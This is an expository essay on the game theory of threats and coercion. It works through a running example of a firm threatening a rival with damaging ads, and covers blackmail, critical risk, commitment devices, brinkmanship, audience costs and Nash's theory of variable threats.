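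One way to repair the test is to ask whether A would want to run the ads if nobody, including future rivals, ever gave in to such demands. The ads would then cost $100 and achieve nothing, so they count as a threat again. If a shop prosecutes every shoplifter at a loss to discourage the next one, the wider test sensibly classes this as a deterrent threat, and the shop may be right to make it.

The test also fails if A hates B enough to pay $100 for the pleasure of ruining it. A would then run the ads even against a rock, so they count as a warning. It is also unclear how a "rock" would behave. In Armstrong's thread, someone asked about an automated rock that always answers "I'll paint it green" with an offer of £10. The builder would threaten that rock. To apply the test, one has to decide how the target would behave if threats could not move it, which is much like deciding where bargaining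 starts.

### Price matching, strikes, lawsuits and blackmail

**"Match this price or I buy elsewhere"** can be a warning or a threat. Suppose the seller asks $100 and a rival asks $90. By the test of what the speaker would do anyway, a buyer who would otherwise go to the rival is giving a warning. But if switching would cost the buyer $25 in delays, buying from the rival would cost $115 in all. That buyer would leave only to put pressure on the seller, so the statement is a threat. On Wertheimer's account neither buyer makes a threat, because the seller has no right to their custom unless they have signed a contract. If the baseline is what usually happens, the statement is a threat when it comes from a regular, whose loss would leave the seller worse off than usual, but not when it comes from a passing stranger.

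Whether a threat is coercive also depends on how much harm it would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a worker who threatens to quit a minimum-wage fast-food job unless the employer matches the pay across the street. This doesn't seem to be coercion, because the employer would lose so little.

**A strike notice.** Measured against what usually happens, the notice is a threat, because workers normally turn up and a strike makes the employer worse off than usual. On Wertheimer's baseline, it depends on what the workers owe. The notice is a threat if the strike would break an agreement not to strike until their contract ends, but not if they are free to stop work. Under the test of what they would do anyway, it is usually a threat, because strikers lose wages and mean to come back. It is a warning if they would refuse the work regardless, for example because a machine is dangerous.

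A supplier writes to a customer, demanding payment of an overdue $1,000 bill and saying it will sue otherwise. The supplier has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and suing costs $300. The letter is a warning, because suing would gain the supplier $300 on average (60 per cent of $1,000, minus $300), so it would sue even if the customer were never going to pay voluntarily. If the bill were $400, suing would lose $60 on average, and the same letter would be a threat.

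Here, "no chance of being met" has to mean only that the customer won't pay voluntarily, because the court might force them to pay. If the test also ruled out forced payment, even the $1,000 lawsuit would look pointless.

If the supplier's claim is sound, neither letter is a threat on Wertheimer's account, because a debtor has no right to avoid a proper lawsuit. If the baseline is what usually happens, the answer depends on which customers we compare the debtor with, since being sued is unusual for most customers but may be quite normal for those who don't pay. Someone in Armstrong's thread raised the similar case of a car owner who threatens to call the police unless the thief returns the car. The owner would probably call the police anyway to get the car back, so this is closer to a warning.

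**Blackmail.** A blackmailer demands money for keeping quiet about an affair. If it is lawful to reveal the affair, and generally lawful to ask people for money, it is puzzling that combining the two is a crime. Berman (2010), in *Blackmail*, states the ordinary rule that blackmail seems to break. Threatening to do something is ordinarily permissible if the act itself is permissible, which he calls bargaining, and ordinarily impermissible if the act is impermissible, which he calls extortion.

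If the secret would normally stay secret, the blackmailer's demand is a threat when measured against what usually happens. On Wertheimer's baseline, it is a threat only if the target has a right to the blackmailer's silence. Basing that right on the fact that disclosure would be part of blackmail is the circular reasoning described above. A right to privacy would avoid the circularity, but it would also seem to forbid disclosing the secret without demanding anything.

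By the test of what the blackmailer would do anyway, a blackmail demand is a threat if he would gain nothing else by publishing the secret. In a case from Armstrong's thread, he would gain something. A newspaper offers a baron $100,000 for a countess's letters, and he offers to sell them to her first for $50,000. He would sell them to the newspaper if she had no way to respond, so by the test he is offering her a bargain. The participant who proposed the case thought most people would still call it blackmail. He added that a narrower definition might be useful in game theory, because the countess should respond differently to the baron than to somebody who would have to pay to publish. The baron would still have a reason to sell the letters if she refused to deal with him.

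According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, White argues that blackmail is wrong because the blackmailer makes the target responsible for preventing something that is the blackmailer's own choice, and in many cases the target should not have to bear that responsibility. This explanation doesn't depend on whether disclosure would be wrong, and it fits the countess's position well. But a buyer who threatens to go elsewhere also makes the seller responsible for keeping the buyer, and few people would object. To tell the two cases apart, White needs a view of which responsibilities people should have to bear, which is close to the moral judgement that Wertheimer's baseline required.

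## Why a target believes a threat

However one classifies A's statement, B has to judge how likely the ads are to follow. Leaving is the better choice once their probability, *p*, is above 60 per cent, because the expected damage is then more than the 300 that the market is worth.

Daniel Ellsberg called this kind of threshold the *critical risk*. He developed the idea in a 1959 lecture series on coercion, and one of the lectures was later published as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968). In the paper's basic game, the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept resistance or punish it.

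The mathematician Bill Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, retells one of the cases from the lecture. In December 1958 a woman in New York passed a bank teller a note saying that she had a glass of acid and would throw it in his face unless he filled a bag with money. He handed over $3,420. To illustrate the choice, Casselman sets the teller's loss at 0 if he refuses and she gives up, 20 if he pays, and 100 if he refuses and she throws the acid. The critical risk is 20 divided by 100, or one in five, so the teller could doubt the threat quite strongly and still be right to pay. For B, the critical risk is 300 divided by 500, or three in five.

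Only the target's losses appear in this fraction. A threat can be credible even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target, though people often say otherwise. Slantchev shows this by changing his model of the Cuban missile crisis so that war has a payoff of −10 for the United States and only −5 for the Soviet Union. The United States would still rather fight than give way, and the Soviet Union would still rather stay clear of the blockade (−2) than fight (−5), so the outcome does not change. The threatener's own losses matter only because they help determine whether it will carry out the penalty.

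A threatener wants the target's critical risk to be low, but in some conflicts a high one is safer for everybody. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg 1960) uses the term for the probability of an American nuclear attack above which the Soviet Union would rather strike first. Ellsberg wanted to raise that threshold, for instance by moving American missiles to submarines, so that a false alarm in Moscow would be less likely to start a war. He called his framework at most "a machine for asking useful questions", and the figures for A and B should be trusted only for that purpose.

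### Why a bigger penalty may not help

A larger penalty lowers the critical risk. If the ads did $1,000 of damage, B should leave once *p* passed 30 per cent, but if they did $5,000, B should leave once it passed 6 per cent. If *p* stayed the same, A could make any threat work by increasing the penalty. But a bigger campaign also costs A more, which gives B more reason to doubt that A will pay for it.

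Suppose each dollar A spends on advertising does $5 of damage to B, and A might run the ads out of spite. B doesn't know how much A would pay for the satisfaction and thinks any amount from $0 to $250 is equally likely.

| Cost of the ads to A | Damage to B | Critical risk | Chance that A runs them, in B's view | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $250 | None, as leaving costs more | 80% | Stays |
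| $100 | $500 | 60% | 60% | Could do either |
| $125 | $625 | 48% | 50% | Leaves |
| $200 | $1,000 | 30% | 20% | Stays |

B gives in only to campaigns that cost between $100 and $150, because smaller ones don't hurt enough and larger ones are too hard to believe. Slantchev doubts, for example, that the United States could deter an invasion of a country of one million people by threatening to destroy Moscow, a city of ten million, with nuclear weapons.

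In the table, A can only choose the size of the campaign and hope that B thinks A is spiteful. A threatener can also change its own situation so that it has better reasons to carry out the penalty or cannot avoid carrying it out.

### Giving up the choice

Ellsberg listed four main ways to make a threat plausible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational, perhaps by actually being irrational.

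A could bind itself by giving a newspaper finished ads and an irrevocable order to print them if B's shop is open on 1 March. This removes the branch on which A runs no ads from the game tree. Slantchev stresses that the target must be able to see such a step and that the threatener must be unable to reverse it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a device that will automatically poison the atmosphere after a nuclear attack, but the device deters nobody because the Americans don't know about it.

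Slantchev uses a small crisis game to show how a state can benefit from being unable to back down. Two states each decide whether to escalate. If both do, each gets −5. If one escalates alone, it gets 1 and the other gets −1, and if neither does, both get 0. In one equilibrium, each escalates with 20 per cent probability and gets −0.2 on average. But if one state can first destroy its own means of backing down, and the other sees it do so, the other will give way and the first gets 1. Strategists call this *burning bridges*, after armies that burned the bridges behind them so that they could not retreat.

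The advantage goes to whoever commits first, so both sides have a reason to hurry. They may commit at the same time and end up with −5 each. Slantchev sees a similar danger in the July crisis of 1914, when the great powers had mobilisation plans they could hardly stop or alter once begun.

A threatener that cuts off its own retreat should still leave the target a way to retreat. Slantchev observes that the Trojans in the *Iliad* made the mistake of repeatedly trying to burn the ships in which the Greeks could have gone home. A would make the same mistake if its early ads ruined the resale value of B's shop and B needed the money from the sale to move.

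An automatic penalty also has to distinguish a refusal from an accident. A warning system sensitive enough to catch a real attack will sometimes react to a falling satellite. Automatic penalties are more practical in trade policy, where many countries have procedures for imposing tariffs on subsidised imports. They may also be more practical for software agents, which could let a target read the code that determines whether they impose the penalty.

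With a *forfeit*, the threatener can still back down but must pay a penalty if it does. Suppose A signs a contract to pay a supplier $150 if B is still open on 1 March and no ads have run. Backing down would now cost A $150 and running the ads would cost $100, so A would run them.

But A and the supplier could cancel the contract after B has refused. The supplier gets nothing if the ads run, so it would probably release A for $20, and A would rather pay $20 than $100. If B foresees this, the contract won't frighten it much. An advertising agency that makes a $60 profit on the campaign would be a better partner, but even it would release A for a sum between $60 and $100. The contract is safe from renegotiation only if the other party values the ads at more than the $100 they cost A.

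Delegation can make a threat believable if the threatener can find someone more willing to carry it out and put them in charge. The threatener might hand the decision to a manager who loathes the target. Slantchev mentions serious Cold War proposals to give West Germany direct control of NATO nuclear weapons, on the ground that Germans could more credibly commit to using them against an invading army than Americans could. But the target also has to believe that the delegate is really in charge. A dictator, for example, may not believe that a president needs the legislature's consent.

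### Reputation and public commitment

A's ads can pay for themselves if they also keep a third firm out of the market. If keeping that firm out is worth another 300 to A, the ads only need to raise the chance that it stays out by more than one in three. Extortion gangs have a similar problem, which the economists Kai Konrad and Stergios Skaperdas studied in *Credible Threats in Extortion* (1997). A gang gets no money from a shop by wrecking it when the owner won't pay, so it needs some other reason to do it, such as making the next owner more likely to pay.

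According to Slantchev, reputation works only if the parties care enough about the future, expect to keep dealing for a long time, and treat behaviour in one dispute as evidence about related ones. Suppose A faces one rival after another in 20 towns. In the last town, A has no later rivals to deter, so it won't run the ads, and the rival there will ignore its threat. Punishing the rival in the nineteenth town therefore can't frighten the one in the twentieth, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town. The game theorist Reinhard Selten made this puzzle famous in 1978 with the example of a chain store. A's reputation can survive if nobody knows which town will be the last, or if rivals can't rule out that A likes a fight.

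A threatener can also have a reputation for honesty. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, credits the political scientist Anne Sartori with the point that states' need to protect their reputation in bargaining makes their threats more credible. A state that bluffs may not be believed later when it is serious.

Public statements put such a reputation at stake. If A's owner announces the campaign to shareholders and would lose $150 worth of standing by backing down, the announcement has the same effect as the $150 contract. But it is harder to undo, because A can't negotiate a release with everyone who heard it. Political scientists use the term *audience costs* for what leaders lose when they fail to carry out a public threat, though how often voters impose such costs is disputed.

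Audience costs are the standard example of *tying hands*, which *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) contrasts with *sinking costs*. A leader who ties their hands suffers later if they back down, but loses nothing if the other side never tests the threat. A leader who sinks costs spends money at once, for example by mobilising troops, and can't recover it whatever happens.

Unlike tying hands, sinking costs doesn't change what A wants to do after a refusal, but it can show B what kind of firm A is. Suppose A could be one of two kinds of firm. One values B's exit at $300 and would not run the ads. The other values it at $800 and would run them in the hope of wearing B down. A now spends $400 on a film studio it doesn't need. The first kind would never do this, because it would lose $100 even if B left. B can conclude that A is the second kind, and should leave if it expects the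 ads to do their full damage.

In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands. One reason is that a public vow, in the example, costs A nothing if B leaves, while the studio costs $400 whatever happens. But the ability to tie hands also creates a greater risk of war, since a leader who has done so may be unable to back out when the other side refuses. Fearon found it puzzling that some real leaders do bluff.

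Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two types differ in two respects at once, namely when the threatener pays and whether the payment depends on what it does later. Combining the two questions gives two further types:

| | A pays whatever it does later | What A pays depends on what it does later |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays now** | Sunk costs: A builds a studio it doesn't need | Reducible costs: A leaves a $150 deposit that it gets back by running the ads |
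| **A pays later** | Instalment costs: A takes a three-year lease on the billboard opposite B | Tied hands: A makes a public vow to run the ads |

Real signals usually mix these types. In Quek's example of a nuclear base that the United States builds in an ally's territory, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. In his experiments, all four types made a threat more credible when costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when costs were low. Politicians seem to read signals much as the theory predicts. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment in which both of Fearon's types affected how resolved a country seemed to members of the Israeli parliament.

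Even a private threat that costs nothing to make can be informative. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2024) argues that threatening another state is dangerous because it changes how that state sees the threatener's intentions, and it may strike first or look for new allies. A state that threatens anyway is therefore more likely to be serious. Similarly, A's private threat might lead B to cut its prices or call its lawyers, and A would have little reason to risk that over a market it hardly wanted. In some equilibria of Trager's model, resolved states do not reveal their resolve, and war can result.

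Trager cites Shuhei Kurizaki's finding that states make threats privately to avoid arousing public feeling in the country they are threatening. A public vow may make B more certain about the ads, but it also makes leaving more humiliating.

### Leaving something to chance

Some penalties are so damaging to both sides that no threatener would impose them deliberately, but a threatener may still be able to create a risk that they happen. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". *Brinkmanship* is the practice of raising such a shared risk until the other side gives way.

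Slantchev explains the idea with a modified game of chess. Both players pay a heavy fine, worse than losing, if one player's knight and the other's queen are both across the middle of the board. Nobody would knowingly complete that combination, so whoever crosses first stops the other from crossing. Now suppose that a referee rolls a die each turn that both pieces are across, and the players pay the fine only on a six. A player might accept a one-in-six risk to scare the other into retreating. If neither retreats, the chance of disaster rises to 31 per cent after two rolls and 52 per cent after four. A player who has blocked their own knight's way back can make the opponent the only one able to end the danger.

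He also works through a model with numbers. A challenger has provoked a defender, who can resist or give in. If the defender resists and the challenger attacks anyway, war breaks out with probability *w*, and otherwise the defender capitulates. A weak challenger will back down only if *w* is above 80 per cent, while a tough one always attacks. The defender can't tell which it faces, but thinks the challenger is tough with probability *x*. With Slantchev's payoffs, resisting is better than giving in when

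*w* < 4(1 − *x*)/*x*.

If *x* is 83 per cent, the formula gives a limit of about 82 per cent, so a risk of 81 per cent is low enough for the defender to accept and still high enough to scare off a weak challenger. Certain war would be too dangerous, because when *w* is 1 the defender resists only if *x* is below 80 per cent. In this model, brinkmanship therefore helps only if *x* is between 80 and 83 per cent. Slantchev notes that the range depends on the payoffs and that even a small improvement matters when the alternative is a humiliating defeat.

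Leaving the penalty to chance is more useful when the penalty is very large compared with what the parties are fighting over. A small risk of the ads wouldn't make B leave, because B's critical risk is 60 per cent. But suppose the only penalty is a price war that would cost B $30,000 and A $10,000. B's critical risk is now 1 per cent. A would never start that war on purpose, but it might accept a 2 per cent risk of one to win an exit worth $300, since that risk costs A $200 on average. The same risk costs B $600 on average, so B should leave.

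The risk has to be real, and neither side can know exactly where the brink is. If B knew how far it could safely go, it would go that far. The side willing to run the greater risk doesn't always win. It may give way because it can't tell that a weaker opponent is bluffing.

All these methods limit the threatener's freedom to change its mind, which is dangerous if it has misjudged the target. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states take this danger much more seriously than Schelling's account implies, and that they avoid tying their hands because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. He examines brinkmanship, alliance treaties, automatic weapons, leaders who seem mad, and small "tripwire" forces, such as the American troops in West Berlin, whose deaths were supposed to draw in the rest of the army. If he is right, Schelling explained how a state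 could make its threats credible but didn't describe how states usually behave.

### Anger as a commitment

A threatener who will punish out of anger doesn't need a contract to make the threat believable. The economist Jack Hirshleifer made this argument in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), and Robert Frank developed it in *Passions within Reason* (1988). Someone known for a bad temper loses money whenever they take revenge, but may seldom have to, because others avoid provoking them. This works only if others can recognise the temper beforehand, and Frank argued that they often can, because the outward signs of emotion are hard to fake.

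Some people try to make their threats believable by pretending to be irrational. Richard Nixon told his adviser Henry Kissinger that it would be good for the Soviet Union and North Vietnam to think he was out of control and might use nuclear weapons. Slantchev reports that the tactic didn't work.

If A simply has a bad temper, a threat adds little, because A would punish B even without it. *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) instead assumes that anger comes from disappointed expectations, so threatening B can make A angrier if B then ignores the threat.

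Their game has the same structure as the one between A and B. The target moves first and chooses whether to share or grab. If it shares, it gets $7 and the threatener gets $13. If it grabs, the threatener can accept $3 and leave the target with $17, or punish, which leaves both with nothing. If both care only about money, the threatener will accept the $3, so the target grabs whether or not it has been threatened.

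Dufwenberg and colleagues define the threatener's *frustration* as the amount it expected to get minus the most it can still get, or zero if that is negative. Its payoff then becomes

own money − θ × frustration × the other player's money,

where θ (theta) measures how strongly frustration makes it want to hurt the other player. Suppose the threatener expected the target to share. It expected $13 and can now get at most $3, so its frustration is 10. Accepting is worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17, or 3 − 170θ, and punishing is worth 0. The threatener will therefore punish if θ is greater than 3/170, or about 0.018. If it expected a grab all along, its frustration is zero and it takes the $3, however large θ is.

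This game has two equilibria if θ is large enough. In one, both players expect sharing, and the threatener would punish a grab. In the other, both expect a grab, and the threatener accepts it. A threat can move the players from the second to the first. If the threatener believes that the target believes the threat, the threatener comes to expect sharing and would be angry enough to punish a grab. The owner of firm A, who expects to gain 300 from B's exit, would be angry enough to punish B only if θ × 300 × 500 exceeds the $100 cost of the ads.

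The theory therefore has several implications that standard game theory lacks. A costless message can change what the target does, and people who have made a threat should punish more often than people who haven't. The most distinctive implication is that a threatener who was more confident the target would comply should punish more, even though that earlier confidence no longer affects how much money anyone can get.

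Dufwenberg and colleagues tested these ideas on 294 people, who played this game and a longer version of it for 20 rounds with changing partners and sums. In half the sessions the second player could send the first a short message, and over half of these messages contained threats. Allowing messages raised the rate of sharing from 41 to 58 per cent. In the shorter game, first players shared 66 per cent of the time after a threat and 46 per cent after any other message. When first players grabbed, second players punished them 43 per cent of the time if they had made a threat and 18 per cent if they had sent another message. Second players who had more strongly expected sharing were also more likely to punish.

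Players whom the experimenters allowed to send messages chose for themselves whether to threaten. Those who said they were willing to punish unfair treatment sent more threats, so some of the difference between 43 and 18 per cent may reflect the kind of person who threatens rather than the effect of making a threat. The link between expectations and punishment is better evidence for the theory, though people who expected sharing may also have differed in other ways.

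The first players seem to have believed the threats too readily. Their critical risk for grabbing was between 53 and 67 per cent, depending on the sums in play, but threateners punished only 43 per cent of grabs on average. In the shorter game, allowing messages raised the first players' average estimate of the chance of punishment from 41 to 60 per cent, while the second players' plans to punish rose only from 38 to 45 per cent.

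### Whether compliance will end the matter

So far B has worried only about what will happen if it stays. It also has to consider what will happen if it leaves. If *s* is the probability that A runs the ads after B has left, and they would hurt B just as much elsewhere, leaving is better only if

500*p* − 500*s* > 300, that is, if *p* − *s* > 0.6.

Suppose B thinks the chance of the ads is 90 per cent if it stays and 40 per cent if it leaves. The difference is only 50 percentage points, so B stays. To get B to leave, A has to make it more confident that leaving will prevent the ads, because making the threat more credible can't raise *p* above 1. This confidence is called *assurance*, and a threat needs it as well as credibility.

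The ways of raising *p* have different effects on *s*. An irrevocable order to print the ads only if B's shop is open keeps *s* low, because B can stop the ads by closing the shop. Anger also keeps *s* low in the theory of Dufwenberg and colleagues, because a threatener who gets what it expected isn't frustrated. But if A hates B, it may run the ads whatever B does. Brinkmanship can raise *s* too, because a crisis may get out of control while the target is backing down.

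A threatener must also have something left to withhold, so a ten-week ad campaign puts less pressure on B as it goes on. Slantchev makes the same point about destroying enemy cities one at a time in a nuclear war, since only the danger to the remaining cities can make the enemy comply.

New demands affect the target in the same way as a penalty that arrives anyway, and they can come from people other than A. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, a person faces a demand for $10,000. Paying may cost them much more than that if it encourages other people to threaten them.

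The prospect of more payments can sometimes assure a victim that paying will prevent the punishment. In *Threats without Binding Commitment*, the economists Steven Shavell and Kathryn Spier (2002) considered a threatener who can't commit either to punish a refusal or to spare a victim who pays. If carrying out the penalty would cost the threatener something, the threat brings in no money. If the threatener would profit from the penalty, whether the threat brings in money depends on how long the two will keep dealing with each other.

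Suppose a blackmailer could sell a secret to a newspaper for $100. If the victim paid him once, he would still sell the secret afterwards, so the victim should pay nothing. A fixed number of payments doesn't help. The blackmailer would sell after the last one, so the victim won't make it, and the same reasoning rules out each earlier payment. But if the payments have no known end, $10 a month may keep the blackmailer quiet as long as he expects to be paid again, because selling the secret would end an income that soon exceeds $100.

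A threatener's power can also weaken assurance, because the strength that makes a threat believable makes it easier to punish a target that has complied, or to come back and ask for more. Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro make this argument in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), as does Reid Pauly in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), where he calls the problem the "assurance dilemma". If $100 is a lot of money for A, B may doubt that A will run the ads, but it needn't worry much about a second campaign. If A is rich enough not to notice the $100, B can easily believe the threat but has less reason to think that leaving will be enough.

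A strong threatener may therefore have to make two binding commitments. A could agree to pay $150 if it runs no ads while B is open, which makes the threat credible, and $1,000 if it runs any after B has gone, which makes it safer for B to comply. This works only if A can't get out of either payment. The second commitment may be harder to arrange, because a firm that has just driven out a rival with threats is unlikely to ask a court to enforce its own promises.

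## How much a threat can extract

So far A has made a fixed demand, that B leave the market. A could instead charge B to stay, but then it has to choose a price. Even if B is sure that A will run the ads if B refuses to pay, and won't if B pays, A can ask for too much or too little.

### What happens if the talks fail

The *disagreement point* is the pair of payoffs the two sides receive if bargaining fails. In the earlier example, the supplier had a 60 per cent chance of winning $1,000 in court, and suing was worth $300 to it on average. If the customer's lawyer would cost $200, the lawsuit would cost the customer $800 on average. The disagreement point is therefore $300 for the supplier and −$800 for the customer, and both would prefer any payment between $300 and $800 to a trial.

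In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to pick one agreement from such a range. He assumed that the two parties bargain equally well and know each other's preferences. His solution is the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. When the parties can pay each other and a dollar is worth the same to both, the product is largest if they gain equally. Settling saves the supplier and the customer $500 between them, so under his solution each gains $250 and the customer pays $550.

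In a 1950 version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash described two ways to derive a solution of this kind. One is to start from general properties that a solution should have and show that only one solution has them all. The other is to model the negotiation itself as a game and work out what the players would do.

The supplier can't do much about its disagreement point, because it would sue anyway, but A can decide whether a breakdown in the talks leads to ads. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, quote a distinction that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten drew in 1972. Bargaining has *fixed threats* if the situation determines what happens without an agreement, and *variable threats* if each party can choose how it would retaliate and commit to doing so.

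### Nash's theory of variable threats

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his theory to cases where the parties choose their threats. Each party first chooses a threat, without knowing the other's choice, and commits to carrying it out if they fail to agree. The threats determine the disagreement point, and the parties then divide the gains from agreement as before.

Suppose A commits to running the ads if B stays, and B commits to staying. If the talks fail, A gets −100 and B gets −200, a total of −300. If they agree, they can share 300, because B's place in the market is worth 300 to whichever firm benefits from it. Agreement therefore gains them 600, or 300 each, so A ends with 200 and B with 100.

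They can reach this result if B either stays and pays A $200 or leaves and receives $100 from A. The threat has reduced B's price for leaving from $300 to $100.

If A could not run ads, the disagreement point would be 0 for A and 300 for B. Those payoffs already total 300, so an agreement would add nothing and A would get 0. Being able to run the ads is therefore worth 200 to A, even though A never runs them.

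The remaining step is to check that each firm has chosen its best threat. The table shows the payoffs after the firms reach an agreement.

| | B commits to staying | B commits to leaving |
|---|---|---|
| **A commits to no ads** | A: 0, B: 300 | A: 300, B: 0 |
| **A commits to ads if B stays** | A: 200, B: 100 | A: 300, B: 0 |

B does better in the left-hand column whatever A has chosen. Given that B will stay, A does better by committing to the ads.

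There is a quicker way to find the answer. Let *T* be the most that the two parties can get together, and let *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub> be their payoffs at the disagreement point. A receives its disagreement payoff plus half the gains, which is

*d*<sub>A</sub> + (*T* − *d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>)/2 = (*T* + *d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>)/2.

*T* doesn't depend on the threats, so A wants to maximize the difference *d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub> and B wants to minimize it. Their choice of threats is therefore a *zero-sum game*, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The game's *value*, *V*, is both the largest difference A can guarantee and the smallest to which B can limit A. A's final payoff is (*T* + *V*)/2, and B's is (*T* − *V*)/2.

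If B stays and A runs no ads, the difference is 0 − 300 = −300. If B stays and A runs the ads, the difference is −100 − (−200) = 100. If B leaves, it is 300. B's best choice is to stay and A's is to run the ads, so *V* is 100. A gets (300 + 100)/2 = 200, and B gets (300 − 100)/2 = 100.

In this example, the formula simplifies to half the amount by which the damage to B exceeds the cost to A, so A gets (500 − 100)/2, or $200. If every dollar of advertising does $5 of damage, each extra dollar A threatens to spend gets A another $2, up to the full $300 for threatening a $150 campaign. A can't get more than that, because B can always walk away with 0.

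Earlier, B could ignore the largest campaigns because it doubted that A would pay for them. Nash, however, assumes that A must carry out its threat if the talks fail.

When B could only comply or refuse, A's cost of punishing mattered only because it affected whether A would carry out the threat. If the two firms instead divide the gains, that cost weakens A's position even when B is sure A would carry out the threat, because A also wants to avoid a breakdown. If the ads cost A $500 or more, the threat would earn it nothing.

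### The coco value

Nash, Howard Raiffa, Selten and others each proposed a theory of variable threats. Kalai and Kalai show that the major solutions all give the same result for two players who know the whole game and can make side payments. They call this result the *coco value*, short for cooperative-competitive, and extend it to some games with private information.

The name comes from splitting every outcome into two parts. The cooperative part gives both players the average of their payoffs, and the competitive part is the amount by which one player is above that average and the other below it. For example, if B stays undisturbed, the payoffs of 0 and 300 become 150 each, with another 150 moved from A to B. The players choose the outcome that maximizes the cooperative part, and the value of the competitive part determines who compensates whom. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*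 (2011) points out that a computer can calculate the result efficiently. *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) defines a value that builds on Nash's idea and coincides with the coco value when there are two players.

In Kalai and Kalai's main example, two hot-dog sellers can each go to the airport, where there are 40 customers, or to the beach, where there are 100. The first seller makes $1 per hot dog and the second makes $2. If both choose the same place, they split the customers. They earn the most in total, $240, if the first goes to the airport and the second to the beach. But if they fail to agree, both will go to the beach, where the first will earn $50 and the second $100. An agreement should preserve that $50 gap, so the first seller should get (240 − 50)/2 = $95 and the second $145. The first makes only $40 at the airport, so the second pays the first $55 to stay away from the beach.

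The first seller is giving a warning rather than a threat if the test is what the seller would do anyway. With the second seller at the beach, the first would earn $50 there and only $40 at the airport. The formula doesn't use this distinction, so it would assign the same $55 to a seller who hated the beach and went there only to apply pressure, provided the payoffs differed by the same amounts.

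Kalai and Kalai derive the coco value from six axioms. One says that a player can't gain by losing an option, which rules out gaining by burning bridges. They defend this axiom with the example of two neighbours who share a lawn. Whoever waters it gets a net benefit of $1, and the other gets $5. Under the coco value, one neighbour waters the lawn and the other pays them $2, leaving each with $3.

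Suppose one neighbour's sprinkler breaks. The other would still rather water the lawn than let it die, so the neighbour with the broken sprinkler might refuse to pay and enjoy the full 5. If that worked, each would have had a reason to break their own sprinkler first. But the neighbour who can still water could give the gardener irrevocable orders to water only if the other pays $4, and then go away. The two commitments contradict each other, and Kalai and Kalai want an arbitrator to balance them rather than reward whoever moved first. The value therefore remains 3 each.

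They admit that this seems wrong if one neighbour owns the lawn and the other merely enjoys looking at it. The owner would water it anyway, so charging for the view looks unfair, and an outcome of 1 and 5 may be more natural. The formula includes payoffs but not property rights, so it gives the same result for a shared lawn as for a private one with the same payoffs.

A similar objection applies to firm A. An arbitrator who followed the formula would award A $200 only for its ability to damage B. Kalai and Kalai don't offer the coco value as a description of how people bargain, and somebody designing a bargaining procedure could give threats no weight.

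### What the $200 depends on

Nash's theory assumes that A must run the ads if the talks fail. If A could reconsider, B could safely ignore the threat, which would then be worth 0 instead of 200. The theory can be used to calculate what a binding threat is worth, but it doesn't cover how to make a threat binding.

Later work relaxes the assumption by letting the parties hurt each other during a long negotiation. In Abreu and Pearce's *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (2007), both parties act and make offers in every period and can sign an enforceable contract at any time. Such a game can produce almost any efficient division that leaves neither party worse off than it could be on its own. Abreu and Pearce then add a very small chance that each party is a stubborn type who follows a fixed strategy regardless of the consequences. A normal party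 can now benefit from imitating a stubborn one.

Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that a party can secure almost its full Nash payoff by demanding its Nash share in every period, refusing anything less, and carrying out Nash's recommended threat until the other side gives in. For A, this would mean running ads every month while keeping open its offer to stop. A has a reason to continue, because giving up would show that it isn't stubborn. The contracts are essential, since without them the parties can't be sure what they will get after an agreement, and many divisions become possible again. Abreu and Pearce also conclude that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in a long game with contracts than in Nash's original game.

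The $200 also depends on side payments. B must be able to pay, the law must let A accept, and a dollar must be worth the same to both. If the firms can't exchange money, A may have to go back to demanding that B leave, which gets A either $300 or nothing. The formula with *T* and *V* requires side payments, though Nash's general theory doesn't.

Even when B can pay, it may not want to hand over $200 at once, because A could come back for more. Schwarz and Sonin, in *A Theory of Brinkmanship Conflicts and Commitments*, study an aggressor who demands concessions under threat of war when neither side can commit to anything. A continuous stream of payments appeases the aggressor better than a lump sum, much as a blackmailer may keep quiet to protect a monthly income. They show that such payments can support a lasting peace if the parties are risk-neutral, but this may be impossible if they are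 risk-averse.

The assumption that both sides know everything is the hardest to keep. Kalai and Kalai can handle private information about things like the weather or the size of a market, because the players can check it after the game, but nobody can check how much ads that never ran would have hurt B. B has an incentive to say they would hardly hurt, and A has to choose a price without knowing whether this is true.

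### Larger demands and more refusals

In the autumn of 1939, Stalin wanted a naval base, several islands and a revised border from Finland, to protect Leningrad against a German attack. His negotiators spent months trying to discover how much Finland would give up. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, by Sechser, recounts that they once pointed at a map and repeatedly asked, "would you perhaps give up this island?" The Finns recognized the tactic and refused to cooperate. Stalin moderated some of his demands but rejected Finnish counteroffers, and the Soviet Union attacked on 30 November. It lost perhaps 127,000 soldiers in the war. Finland ceded more land than Stalin had first demanded, but Sechser still counts the threat as a failure because threats are meant to win concessions without fighting.

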